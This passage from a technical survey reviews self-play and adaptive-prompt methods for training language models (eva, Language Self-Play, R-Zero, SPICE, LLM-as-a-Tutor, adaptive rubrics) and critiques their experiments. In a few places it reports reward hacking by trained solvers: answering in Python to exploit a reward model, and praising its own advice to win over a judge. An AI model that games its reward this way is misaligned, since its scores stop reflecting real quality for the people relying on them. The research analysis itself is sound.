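The first two rows are the fairest comparison because both solvers start from the same model, train on the same number of prompts and learn from their own current responses. The 4.7-point lead for eva is better evidence than the offline result, where the solver had an extra round of training. But it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from selecting prompts and how much from rewriting them, because Ye and colleagues ran those ablations only offline.

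The ICML abstract by Ye and colleagues instead compares 52.6% with 62.4%, a gain of 9.8 points, but the second solver trained on three times as many prompts. The paper has no ordinary RLOO run with 20,000 or 30,000 prompts. If ordinary RLOO's score rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of prompts, it would be about 58.8% at 30,000, and eva's lead would be 3.6 points. But ordinary RLOO might equally have levelled off near 62.7% long before 60,000 prompts, in which case eva's lead at 30,000 would be close to zero. Another useful control would be three passes over the original 10,000 prompts, the obvious option for a developer who has no others.

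eva does come within 0.3 points of ordinary RLOO on Arena-Hard with a sixth of the human prompts, although it remains 1.9 points behind on AlpacaEval 2. Its scores also kept rising after the human prompts ran out. With the batch sizes that Ye and colleagues describe, this happens after about 17,000 or 18,000 training prompts, so the last 10,000 prompts in eva's longest run were all rewrites. Over that stretch, the solver improved on all three benchmarks.

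Changing the settings made little difference. The final Arena-Hard score was 61.3% when rewrites made up a quarter of each batch instead of half, and 62.0% when they made up three quarters. With more rewrites of each selected prompt, it was 63.0%. All three scores are within 1.1 points of the score with default settings.

### Repeated rounds and diminishing returns

Ye and colleagues also ran offline eva for several rounds. The table shows Arena-Hard win rates, and both columns for each size share a first round on human prompts.

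| Round | Human prompts, 10,000 per round | eva, 10,000 per round | Human prompts, 20,000 per round | eva, 20,000 per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| 2 | 59.8 | 60.1 | 47.0 | 59.5 |
| 3 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 46.8 | 60.0 |
| 4 | – | 62.2 | – | 61.4 |

With 10,000 prompts per round, eva's gains shrink from 8.5 points to 1.9 and then 0.2. Gains from human prompts also shrink, from 8.2 points to 1.4. In the third round, eva leads human prompts by 0.8 points, or four benchmark prompts.

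With 20,000 prompts per round, the human-prompt baseline falls by more than 6 points while eva keeps improving. Ye and colleagues conjecture that this kind of failure reflects a loss of plasticity, meaning that a network becomes less able to learn after long training, and that eva's new prompts counteract it. But the amount of training on human prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the solver with 10,000 human prompts per round scored 61.2% after training on 30,000 in total, and a single round on 60,000 gave 58.9%. The training settings may have suited the collapsed run badly, since Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they had no time to search extensively for better ones. Training with eva may be more stable than training on human prompts, but one collapsed run is weak evidence for that, and the 13-point lead in the third round is a poor measure of how useful eva's prompts are.

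It is also unclear whether the later eva rounds used new human prompts. The algorithm rewrites the prompts from the previous round, but the labels in the tables could mean that each round started from a new part of UltraFeedback. A run with 60,000 prompts per round avoids this problem because its first round used the whole dataset. Its score rose from 58.9% to 59.6% after one eva round and 61.9% after two, but no control run trained for two more rounds on the original prompts. The number of prompts hardly affected the score after eva's first round, which was 60.1% with 10,000 prompts, 59.5% with 20,000 and 59.6% with 60,000.

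Besides the loss of plasticity, Ye and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the diminishing returns. The first is that the solver generates all offline responses before the round starts, so they resemble its current behaviour less and less as it trains. Online training avoids this problem, yet the longest RLOO run with eva ended at 62.4%, almost the same as offline eva's 62.2%. Outdated responses are therefore probably not the only limit, although the online scores were still rising when the run stopped.

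Another possible reason is that the prompts become too hard for the solver to answer well. In a small experiment, Ye and colleagues had the solver improve its best response to each prompt before DPO training, which raised the score after one eva round from 60.1% to 61.9%. This suggests that better responses help, but the same step might have helped just as much with human prompts. Their complexity ratings also fit this explanation poorly. On a scale from 1 to 5, Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the original prompts 2.90 on average and those from three successive eva rounds 3.84, 3.92 and 3.98. Nearly all of the increase came in the first round, as did most of the solver's improvement. Perhaps later rewriting doesn't change the prompts enough to teach the solver much.

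The remaining explanation is that the reward model may score responses to unfamiliar prompts inaccurately. In eva, such errors would distort both the DPO pairs and the reward gaps, because both depend on the same scores. Ye and colleagues suggest training the reward model further as the prompts change, but they kept it fixed in all their experiments.

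## Language Self-Play: one model writes and answers the prompts

eva's prompt writer follows fixed instructions and never learns, and it may be a much larger model than the solver. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, take self-play more literally. In their method, Language Self-Play (LSP), which they developed at Meta, one small model writes the prompts, responds to them and learns from both roles. LSP needs no training prompts from outside, but it does need a reward model, and that model depends on preference data from earlier work.

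### How the two roles learn

To get a prompt, LSP instructs the model to write an input that will stress-test another language model. To get a response, it gives the model that prompt with no further instructions. Kuba and colleagues call the model the challenger when it writes prompts.

In each iteration, the writer produces $N$ prompts and the solver writes $G$ responses to each. Let $R(q_i,a_i^j)$ be the reward model's score for the $j$-th response to prompt $q_i$, $V(q_i)$ the average of the $G$ scores on that prompt, and $\bar V$ the average of $V$ over all $N$ prompts. The advantages are

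$$A_{\mathrm{Sol}}(q_i,a_i^j) = R(q_i,a_i^j) - V(q_i), \qquad A_{\mathrm{Ch}}(q_i) = \bar V - V(q_i).$$

The solver's advantage is the GRPO advantage without the division by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward stay small. The writer's advantage is positive for prompts on which the solver scores below average. A single update to the shared parameters combines the two.

Here is an example with two prompts, two responses to each and invented scores:

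| Prompt | Scores | $V$ | Solver's advantages | Writer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: compare two kinds of school | 8, 6 | 7 | +1, −1 | −2 |
| B: design a submarine | 5, 1 | 3 | +2, −2 | +2 |

The update makes the better response to each prompt more likely and makes the writer more likely to produce prompts like B. If both responses to B had scored 3, the solver would have learned nothing from B, but the writer's advantage would still be +2, which is the usual problem with minimising reward.

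A KL penalty discourages both roles from moving away from the original model. Against a fixed solver, the writer's best distribution is $\mu(q) \propto \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)\,e^{-V(q)/\beta}$, where $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)$ is the original model's probability of writing prompt $q$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the original model is $e^{60}$ times less likely to write a string of gibberish than a sensible prompt, the solver would have to score 6 points lower on the gibberish for the writer to produce both equally often. The penalty therefore deters meaningless prompts, as Kuba and colleagues intend, but it does little to deter fluent requests for something impossible.

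The sample prompts in the paper seem to move in that direction, though three examples can't establish a trend. The prompt after 500 iterations was to compare how Montessori and traditional classrooms approach project-based learning. After 1,000, it was to design a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank, and after 1,500, to create a new programming language combining Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters. The solver's responses to the last two prompts each include a warning that the task might be impossible, followed by an attempt. The submarine response gives the pressure at 100 metres as about 1,000 times that at sea level, but it is actually about 11 times.

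### Python answers and the seven-point self-reward

In some experiments, the game eventually degenerated into nonsense. With a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, the solver often learned to answer most prompts in Python, even when code was clearly unhelpful. The reward model presumably overrated code. Self-play was probably not the only cause, because Kuba and colleagues found that higher scores from this reward model didn't lead to better benchmark results with any of their training methods. They used a different reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, for the experiments they report.

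LSP also adds a second score, the self-reward. A frozen copy of the original model grades each prompt and response together, giving one point for each of seven criteria met. Two criteria concern the prompt, such as whether it is clear and specific, and five concern the response, such as whether it answers the core of the question. LSP adds this score to the solver's reward and adds its average over the responses, $V_Q$, to the writer's reward, which becomes $-V + V_Q$.

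Without the self-reward, the two roles' average rewards on a prompt are $V$ and $-V$, so the game is zero-sum. Kuba and colleagues call this version LSP-Zero. With the self-reward, the two averages add up to $2V_Q$, so both roles gain from a clear prompt with a good response. In the example above, suppose prompt A has an average quality score of 6. The writer's reward for it is then −7 + 6 = −1, and its incentive to write prompt B depends on B's quality score:

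| Average quality score on B | Writer's reward for B | Writer's advantage for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | +2 | +1.5 |

With the self-reward, the writer thus gains nothing from a low-quality prompt, even when the solver scores badly on it. In the middle row, both graders score B four points below A, so the writer's reward is the same for both prompts. The writer's reward is now highest where the graders disagree, with the original model scoring the responses high and the reward model scoring them low. Some of these prompts will be hard ones whose flawed responses a small model scores too high, but others will be prompts that the reward model scores wrongly.

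Kuba and colleagues found that self-play could continue "effectively, indefinitely" with the self-reward. But they report benchmark results only for finished models, so readers can't see how performance changed during a long run.

### Win rates, ties and a second round of training

The experiments use Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model from Meta. The baseline was trained with GRPO on Alpaca, a public set of instructions. GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses on AlpacaEval with the original model's. In a second experiment, Kuba and colleagues started self-play from the GRPO-trained model instead of the original.

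| Training | Win rate, starting from the original model (%) | Win rate, starting from the GRPO model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on Alpaca | 40.9 | – |
| LSP-Zero (no self-reward) | 40.1 | 40.0 |
| LSP (with self-reward) | 40.6 | 43.1 |

A model with a 41% win rate can still be better than its opponent here, because the judge can also declare a tie. According to Kuba and colleagues, the original model wins, ties and loses equally often against itself, so the baseline is 33% and all the trained models are above it. This doesn't quite prove that the trained models improved. Kuba and colleagues sampled responses at a temperature close to zero, which makes a model give almost the same response every time, so ties should be especially common when the original model is compared with itself. A trained model that only words its responses differently might tie less often. With 40% wins, 20% ties and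 40% losses, it would beat the baseline without being any better. The paper reports only wins, so it doesn't rule this out.

The first experiment shows that self-play without training prompts came close to GRPO with them. The three win rates differ by at most 0.8 points, or about six of AlpacaEval's 805 questions, and each has a standard error of about 1.7 points. With errors that large, LSP's half-point lead over LSP-Zero is no evidence that the self-reward helps. The second experiment, where the lead was 3.1 points, is better evidence.

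Most of LSP's gain in the second experiment seems to come from the benchmark's 80 Vicuna questions, which are open-ended conversational requests. The win rate on these rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, an increase of 14 wins. The overall gain of 2.2 points amounts to about 18 wins if every question counts equally, which leaves only about four for the other 725 questions. The comparison also lacks a run with longer GRPO training, so extra training could explain part of the gain.

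LSP made the GRPO model worse on Koala, a set of typical chatbot requests. Kuba and colleagues suspect the generated prompts are too uniform in style and name greater diversity as a goal for future work. They also acknowledge that the quality of the reward model limits how good the solver can become.

### Rewarding the writer for medium difficulty

Three related systems use questions with definite answers, which lets them reward the writer for questions that the solver gets right about half the time. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate writer and solver from the same base model, without any outside questions. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both roles but lets only the writer see a document from the web. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Few, which adds a small number of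 human-labelled examples to R-Zero. In the table, $p$ is the share of the solver's responses that match the reference answer.

| System | Writer's reward | Reference answer | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | $1-2\lvert p-0.5\rvert$, minus a repetition penalty | Solver's most common answer | None |
| SPICE | $e^{-(p(1-p)-0.25)^2/0.02}$ | Taken from the document | 20,000 documents |
| R-Few | Same as R-Zero | Solver's most common answer; existing labels for human examples | About 2,300 or 11,600 labelled examples |

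Both formulas give the maximum reward of 1 at $p = 0.5$. If three quarters of the responses match, the writer gets 0.5 in R-Zero and 0.82 in SPICE. If all of them match, it gets 0 in R-Zero and 0.04 in SPICE.

Liu and colleagues compared several writer rewards on Qwen3-4B-Base. Their own rule averaged 44.9% over eleven mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, R-Zero's averaged 43.6%, and a rule that gives higher rewards for lower success rates, but nothing for questions the solver always fails, averaged 40.7%. The scores for this last rule match, on all eleven benchmarks, those they report for Absolute Zero, a separate system that generates coding tasks and uses no documents. The comparison therefore probably doesn't isolate the effect of the reward or give direct evidence against favouring the hardest solvable questions.

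### Where the answers come from

R-Zero's main weakness is how it determines the correct answers. The solver attempts each question ten times, and its most common answer is treated as correct for training, so $p$ measures agreement rather than accuracy. An ambiguous question that splits the solver's responses evenly therefore earns the writer the maximum reward. R-Zero removes some of the worst cases by keeping only questions on which three to seven responses agree.

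Huang and colleagues checked the training answers to 200 questions from each of the first three rounds against answers from GPT-4o. As the questions became harder, the share of correct training answers fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. R-Zero still raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 49.9% over three rounds. With an untrained question writer, the average reached 45.0%, so training the writer accounts for about two thirds of the gain. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it accounts for only about a third of the gain.

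The 4-billion-parameter model's performance dropped sharply after the third round, and smaller models started to decline earlier. Wrong training answers can't fully explain the decline, because the 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline when about 71% of its training answers were correct, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model also loses diversity and amplifies its own biases when it trains only on text it has produced.

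They also tried using one model for both roles, as LSP does. Its performance peaked after one round, and by the third only 33% of its training answers were correct, compared with 49% for separate models. These figures come from a second check that used Gemini's answers as the true ones. Tool-R0, a similar system for training models to use software tools, also worked better with separate models, according to *SPADE* (2026). This strengthens the case against sharing parameters, but the problem may be worst when the model also has to supply the answers. SPICE shares parameters too, yet Liu and colleagues report steady improvement over 640 iterations.

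In SPICE, the writer takes both the question and its answer from a document, so it can write questions that are hard for the solver but have a known answer. Given a passage about the solar system, an early version of the writer wrote a question about the diameter of the Moon. A later version wrote one about how far an alien planet must be from its star for the planet's moon to produce perfect eclipses, and the answer was the distance from Earth to the Sun given in the passage. Removing the documents lowered the average score from 43.9% to 40.7%.

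SPICE beat R-Zero on all four base models that Liu and colleagues tried. But some of the scores look wrong. On OctoThinker-8B, SPICE's score is identical to the best competing method's on seven of the eleven benchmarks, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The advantage of using documents is plausible, but it needs independent confirmation.

R-Few anchors self-play with human-labelled examples. The writer sees up to five of them before it writes a question, and the solver trains on medium-difficulty questions from both the writer and the human-labelled set. With the larger set of 11,600 examples, R-Few averaged 56.7% over nine benchmarks on Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 53.7% for R-Zero and 56.0% for a model trained on the full set of 232,000. Yu and colleagues didn't train a solver on the 11,600 examples alone, so it is unclear how much self-play added. Training the writer seemed to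 help, since using an untrained one lowered the mathematics average from 71.0% to 68.0%.

### Diversity and plateaus

Yu and colleagues also tracked the questions that R-Zero generates. Diversity, which they measured by the variety of two-word sequences, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then recovered, but only because the questions became much longer, and longer questions contain more word combinations. The extra length seems to explain much of the rise in their difficulty too. The length and diversity of R-Few's questions stayed stable.

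R-Zero has a repetition penalty, and removing it lowered the mathematics average from 49.1% to 45.8%. But the penalty only compares wording within a batch, and *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that a writer can avoid it by reusing old questions in later rounds or by testing the same skill in different words. LSP has no diversity reward, though its KL penalty may preserve some variety.

LSP also trains the solver on every prompt the writer produces. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a strict filter on generated tasks kept self-play stable with every reward tested, including one based on the solver's agreement with itself. No reward kept it stable without the filter. If this also holds for open-ended prompts, adding a self-reward won't be enough to keep LSP improving indefinitely.

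Later systems for open-ended tasks add some of these missing parts. *SCOPE* (2026) bases its tasks on documents, as SPICE does, and uses quality filters and a length penalty, each of which prevented a different kind of reward hacking. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no reward model. Its writer supplies a hint with each question, and DPO trains the solver to prefer the response it gives with the hint over the one it gives without it.

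J-Zero (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) is the system closest to LSP. As in LSP, the writer gets a higher reward when a reward model gives the solver low scores, but J-Zero also penalises repetition and trains the solver only on the prompts with the widest spread of scores. It also keeps training the reward model, on pairs of responses whose ranking Chu and colleagues assume in advance. For example, they assume that the solver's response is better than the writer's, because only the solver has trained to answer. This is doubtful in the first round, when the two models have only just begun to diverge. Nevertheless, J-Zero improved for at least ten rounds, whereas R-Zero and G-Zero declined after two. Chu and colleagues didn't test LSP, but a version of J-Zero with a frozen reward model did worse, which fits Kuba and colleagues' view that the reward model limits the solver.

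## LLM-as-a-Tutor: adding constraints when responses look alike

Language Self-Play and J-Zero choose prompts based on the scores a reward model gives the solver's responses. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model, the tutor, to compare two responses directly. If both are good and hardly differ, the tutor adds a requirement to the prompt. Otherwise it leaves the prompt unchanged.

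### Rewards from a rubric

The solver's reward in this system comes from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for judging responses to one particular prompt. An LLM judge scores the response on each criterion from 0 to 100, and the reward is the weighted average:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, J(y \mid x, r_k).$$

Here $r_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ is its weight, and $J$ is the judge's score. The weights add up to 1.

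*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asks how to test for carbon dioxide. One criterion, worth 9 points, requires the response to mention limewater turning milky. A judge can check this easily, but a response that also rambles about the solubility of calcium carbonate gets the same 9 points as a concise one.

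Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no single correct answer, but they can saturate. Once every rollout meets every criterion, GRPO gets no signal.

### What the tutor does

Before training, the tutor writes a base rubric for each prompt. At the start of every pass through the prompts, the system then does the following for each one:

1. The solver writes two responses.
2. The tutor assesses each response for accuracy, completeness, depth and execution, and then compares the two.
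3. If either response has a real weakness, if one is better, or if they take different approaches, the prompt stays as it is. The tutor's instructions are to leave the prompt unchanged when in doubt.
4. Otherwise, the tutor looks for something that neither response attempted and appends one constraint on content, situation, style or format. It also writes one or two criteria for the constraint.
5. The system adds these criteria to the rubric and rescales all the weights.

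GRPO then trains the solver with eight rollouts per prompt. Constraints accumulate, so a prompt can gain another one in the next pass.

Suppose a rubric has two original criteria with weights of 0.4 and 0.2 after rescaling, and a new criterion for the added constraint with a weight of 0.4. If every rollout fully meets the original criteria but only half meet the constraint, that half get a reward of 100 and an advantage of +1, while the rest get a reward of 60 and an advantage of −1. Without the constraint, every advantage would have been zero.

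### The workplace email

The paper's main example is a request for a friendly email to an employee whose daughter has been ill. The email should welcome the employee back and explain that company policy requires a doctor's note for absences of more than two days. Every rollout scored 100. The tutor then added a requirement that the email give the policy's specific name, and the mean score fell to 92.5 with a standard deviation of 14.9.

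These figures are consistent with a group of eight rollouts in which six score 100, one scores 80 and one scores 60. Their advantages would be about +0.5, −0.8 and −2.2 respectively, so GRPO would mainly discourage the worst response.

The scores use only the base rubric, which excludes the criteria for the new constraint, so the solver did worse on the original task when it also had to meet that constraint. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern across the training set, where prompts with added constraints had lower and more varied scores on their original criteria.

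The constraint itself is bad because the prompt never names the policy. The response that scored 100 inserts the placeholder "[Company Policy Name]", and the one that scored 60 tells the employee to ask a supervisor. In a worse example from the paper, the prompt asks about five language-teaching methods, and the tutor adds a requirement to cite their originators. The response presented as the better one credits Total Physical Response to a Peter Smith (it was James Asher) and Suggestopedia to a Joseph K. Kachru (it was Georgi Lozanov). The other response credits Suggestopedia to Ivan Pavlov. Requiring facts the solver doesn't know may teach it to invent more plausible ones.

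### Appending and rewriting

Let $S(x)$ be the set of responses that meet every requirement in prompt $x$. Appending a constraint $c$ gives

$$S(x \oplus c) = S(x) \cap S(c) \subseteq S(x),$$

so any response that fully satisfies the longer prompt also satisfies the original. The base rubric stays in force too, and the solver keeps earning reward for the original task. A rewrite offers no such guarantee. A model that rewrites the email prompt to make it harder might ask for a complete attendance policy, and a good response to that would be useless to someone who wanted a friendly email. Repeated rewriting, as in eva, can drift further at every step.

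The guarantee is of little use if the requirements conflict. If a prompt needs ten detailed points, for example, no response can also meet a 50-word limit. Such conflicts seem to be rare. Two LLM judges audited 441 of the tutor's constraints and rated 98.8% and 99.7% of them as compatible with the rest of the prompt, and 96.6% and 99.5% as preserving its intent.

Kim and colleagues also claim that appending a constraint can never make a prompt easier for any solver. This doesn't follow, because a constraint changes what the solver writes as well as what counts as success. For example, telling the solver to state the units at every step of a physics problem could make a correct answer more likely.

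The experiments provide only weak evidence for appending constraints. In an ablation that used the same trigger for every method, appending a constraint averaged 43.19 across three benchmarks, rewriting the whole prompt averaged 42.88, and replacing the previous constraint in each pass averaged 42.39. Appending beat rewriting by 0.48 points on one benchmark, 0.44 on another and 0.01 on the third.

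### Responses that fail alike

Comparing responses can detect saturation, but it is much less useful when the solver fails the same way every time. If both responses contain the same mistake and the tutor detects it, the prompt stays unchanged, even though GRPO may get no useful signal from it. If the tutor doesn't detect the mistake, it adds a constraint to a prompt that the solver already can't handle. Adding constraints couldn't fix such a prompt, because the solver would need a hint or an easier version.

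Kim and colleagues argue that this hardly matters with rubrics, which give partial credit. They scored eight rollouts from the untrained solver on each of 3,891 prompts. Only 91 prompts had identical scores across all eight. Every rollout scored 100 on 84 of these, and no prompt had all eight rollouts score 0.

But responses can fail in the same way without scoring 0 or tying exactly. Eight responses with the same factual error might score between 58 and 62, and GRPO would magnify those small differences. About a quarter of the prompts had a standard deviation below 3, but the paper doesn't report how many of those also had low average scores.

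These counts also suggest that complete saturation was a fairly small problem. Only 2.3% of prompts gave no signal before training, yet the tutor added constraints to 25.8% of all prompts in its first pass. The prompts it chose had an average score of 90.8 and an average standard deviation of 6.2, compared with 78.2 and 10.0 for the rest. The tutor picked prompts that were easier and produced less variation, but most of them could still have provided a training signal.

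Two responses can look alike even when a larger group would vary. A solver that writes an excellent response 80% of the time will write two in a row 64% of the time, but a group of eight will include at least one weaker response 83% of the time. However, showing the tutor four or eight responses separated the prompts about as well as showing it two, and took two or four times as long, respectively.

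The tutor isn't trained, so it has no incentive to make the solver fail. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) does train a model to add constraints, and rewards it for the share of constraints that the solver breaks. A filter cancels the reward for contradictory instructions, but a valid constraint that the solver can never meet still earns a high reward. Training the constraint writer still seemed to help. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, a 7-billion-parameter solver's score rose from 73.9% to 75.9% with an untrained writer and to 78.6% with a trained one.

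### Benchmark results

In the main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was the solver, and the larger Qwen3-8B was both the tutor and the training judge. Kim and colleagues sampled 4,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and trained for three passes. They tested the models on FollowBench, AdvancedIF and InfoBench, which all measure how well a model follows instructions with several requirements. GPT-5-mini judged the responses.

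The table gives averages over five metrics from the three benchmarks, with standard errors.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-1.7B) | 49.12 ± 0.34 |
| Fine-tuning on the tutor's own responses | 46.05 ± 0.14 |
| Fixed prompts, base rubrics | 50.51 ± 0.27 |
| Untargeted rewriting (Evol-Instruct) | 50.24 ± 0.27 |
| Fixed prompts, adaptive rubrics | 51.04 ± 0.13 |
| Re-implementation of eva | 51.04 ± 0.40 |
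| LLM-as-a-Tutor | 51.96 ± 0.23 |

Training with the tutor scored 1.45 points higher than training on fixed prompts, which roughly doubles the gain from reinforcement learning. It also beat the re-implemented eva by 0.92 points, about two standard errors of the difference. The lead over eva was 0.91 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, so the result doesn't depend on a single judge. The tutor added 15% to the training time.

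Kim and colleagues trained each model once and evaluated it five times. The standard errors come from those five evaluations, so they reflect randomness in the solver's test responses and the judge's scores, but not differences between training runs.

The benchmarks also suit the method. FollowBench makes its tasks harder by adding constraints, as the tutor does with training prompts. By the end of training, 54% of the prompts had at least one extra constraint. A creative-writing test with only 32 prompts gives a little evidence of wider benefits, with a score for following instructions of 5.38 with the tutor and 5.21 with fixed prompts. Kim and colleagues didn't test factual questions, safety or multi-turn conversation, and they acknowledge that added constraints may help less there.

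### How much does the choice of prompts matter?

The selection ablations all append constraints, but each chooses the prompts differently. Their averages use only one metric from each benchmark, so they are lower than the averages above. On the same three metrics, training on fixed prompts averages 42.02.

| Prompts that receive a constraint | Average score |
|---|---|
| All of them (always) | 42.13 |
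| Low variance in rubric scores | 42.54 |
| Two responses with similar embeddings | 42.61 |
| Alike, judged on Qwen3-8B's responses (mismatched) | 42.81 |
| Random 28% | 42.82 |
| Alike, judged on the solver's responses (tutor) | 43.19 |

Adding constraints to randomly selected prompts produced 0.80 points of the tutor's 1.17-point gain over fixed prompts. Adaptive selection therefore accounts for at most about a third of the gain, much as in eva's ablations. Random selection even beat the re-implemented eva, which averaged 42.50 on these metrics.

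The remaining 0.37 points are hard to interpret. The paper gives no standard errors for these averages, but if the evaluation noise is similar to the main experiment's, the standard error of a difference is about 0.3 points. Also, the tutor in the always, random, variance and similarity versions wrote constraints without seeing any responses, whereas in the full method it could target something both responses had left out. The lead could therefore come from better constraints, better selection, or both.

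Always adding a constraint helped least, barely beating fixed prompts. This fits the idea that extra difficulty hurts when the solver is still struggling. The result of the mismatched version, in which the tutor judged the stronger model's responses, also fits. The tutor added constraints to 47% of prompts, including some that the smaller solver had presumably not mastered, and this version scored the same as random selection.

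Low variance was a poor guide to which prompts needed constraints, although variance is the standard signal for difficulty in mathematics. This may be because variance is low both when all the responses are good and when all are mediocre, so some constraints are added to prompts that are already too hard.

### Why the comparison with eva is not a replication

Kim and colleagues' version of eva keeps the rule of selecting prompts by reward gap and the rewriting instructions, but differs from the system Ye and colleagues tested in nearly every other way.

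| | Original eva | Re-implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | Gemma-2-9B-it | Qwen3-1.7B |
| Starting prompts | UltraFeedback | WildChat |
| Training method | DPO, RLOO and others | GRPO |
| Reward | Usually the ArmoRM-8B reward model | Rubric scores from Qwen3-8B |
| Prompt writer | Probably Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen3-8B |
| Benchmarks | Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 | FollowBench, AdvancedIF, InfoBench |

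Using the same solver, writer and judge for every method makes the comparison fairer, but a score of 51.04 neither confirms nor contradicts eva's original gains. (Kim and colleagues list a Skywork model as eva's original reward model, but Ye and colleagues' default was ArmoRM.)

The change of reward matters most, because eva compares reward gaps across prompts. As *MatrixReward* (2026) points out, rubrics don't put different prompts on a common numerical scale. If two responses differ on exactly one requirement, the reward gap is 25 points when the rubric has four equally weighted criteria and 10 points when it has ten. eva would be two and a half times as likely to select the prompt with four criteria, only because its rubric is shorter. The re-implementation also writes a new rubric after every rewrite, and the new rubric alone can change the gap. The tutor's comparison avoids the problem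 because both responses answer the same prompt.

The two methods also choose different prompts to change. eva rewrites those on which the solver's responses differ a lot, whereas the tutor changes those on which the responses are alike. The 0.92-point difference therefore combines the effects of which prompts the system changes, whether it appends or rewrites, and whether the writer sees the solver's responses, and the experiment can't separate them.

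### Changing the rubric instead

When all the responses to a prompt get the same score, the rubric may be at fault. *SCOPE* found that rubrics written by a 4-billion-parameter model often contain criteria that any on-topic response would satisfy. In such cases, a better rubric could give the responses different scores without any change to the prompt.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) adapts rubrics while training a model that searches the web and writes long reports. At each training step, a language model compares the solver's rollouts and proposes new criteria. Some reward strengths that the rubric doesn't cover, and others penalise bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. The system drops criteria on which every rollout gets the same score and keeps those whose scores vary most. Training with only the initial rubrics lowered the average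 score by up to 2 points.

Rezaei and colleagues compare the current solver's responses with those of an earlier model and turn the differences into criteria. They report gains of up to 8% over fixed rubrics. New criteria can also catch tricks that emerge during training, such as describing the response's own advice as highly relevant to get an undeserved high score from the judge.

Adapting the rubric can only reveal existing differences between responses. If eight responses are practically interchangeable, no sensible criterion will separate them, but a new constraint can make the solver write responses that differ from one another. The constraint is also visible to the solver, whereas an extra criterion may penalise it for missing something the user never asked for. A rubric, however, can also become more lenient. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*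 (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes CoCA, a system that tightens criteria that every response meets and relaxes those that none meet, so that partial progress earns some reward. This helps with failures shared by all the responses, which the tutor has to leave alone.

CoCA also samples responses from the solver while showing it the rubric, to test whether the solver fails because it lacks the ability. If the solver then meets a criterion that it otherwise always misses, CoCA can train it to meet that criterion without seeing the rubric. With Qwen3-8B, CoCA averaged 66.4 over seven benchmarks, compared with 64.0 for fixed rubrics and 65.4 for Rezaei and colleagues' method. The extra training on rubric-guided responses may explain part of that lead.

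In Kim and colleagues' own comparison, changing the prompt scored 51.96 and adapting the rubric scored 51.04, although adaptive rubrics did slightly better on InfoBench. But their adaptive-rubric baseline is much simpler than DR Tulu. It updates the rubric once per pass instead of at every step, never removes a criterion, and adds one only if the existing rubric covers none of the failures the tutor has noticed. The two approaches could also be combined by changing the prompt only when no fair criterion separates the responses. Kim and colleagues call the approaches complementary but didn't test them together.

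## How adaptive prompts combine with DPO and related methods

LLM-as-a-Tutor trains its solver with GRPO, but eva's main offline results come from DPO, which trains on the best and worst of several responses to each prompt. DPO uses only which of the two has the higher reward, not the size of the gap. This affects what prompt selection can add and whether eva's theoretical argument for large gaps works.

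### The DPO loss and the reward identity

Let $y_+$ be the preferred response to prompt $x$ and $y_-$ the rejected one. DPO compares how much training has changed their log-probabilities:

$$\Delta_\theta(x) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the solver and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. $\Delta_\theta$, the contrast, is positive if training has favoured the preferred response. The loss for the pair is

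$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(x)\big),$$

which falls as the contrast grows.

Rafailov and colleagues derive this loss from their formula for the best solver under the KL penalty, $\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

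$Z(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's:

$$r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-) = \beta\,\Delta^*(x),$$

where $\Delta^*$ is the contrast for the best solver. This is the identity that eva relies on.

eva's DPO runs use $\beta = 0.05$, so a reward difference of 0.1 corresponds to a contrast of 0.1/0.05 = 2 nats (units of natural logarithm). If the reference model is equally likely to write either response, the best solver writes the better one $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as often as the other. A reward difference of 0.02 gives 0.4 nats, a factor of about 1.5, and a difference of 0.6 gives 12 nats, a factor of about 160,000.

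### DPO ignores the size of the gap

The best solver would therefore treat these pairs very differently, but the DPO loss has no term for the reward. Its gradient is

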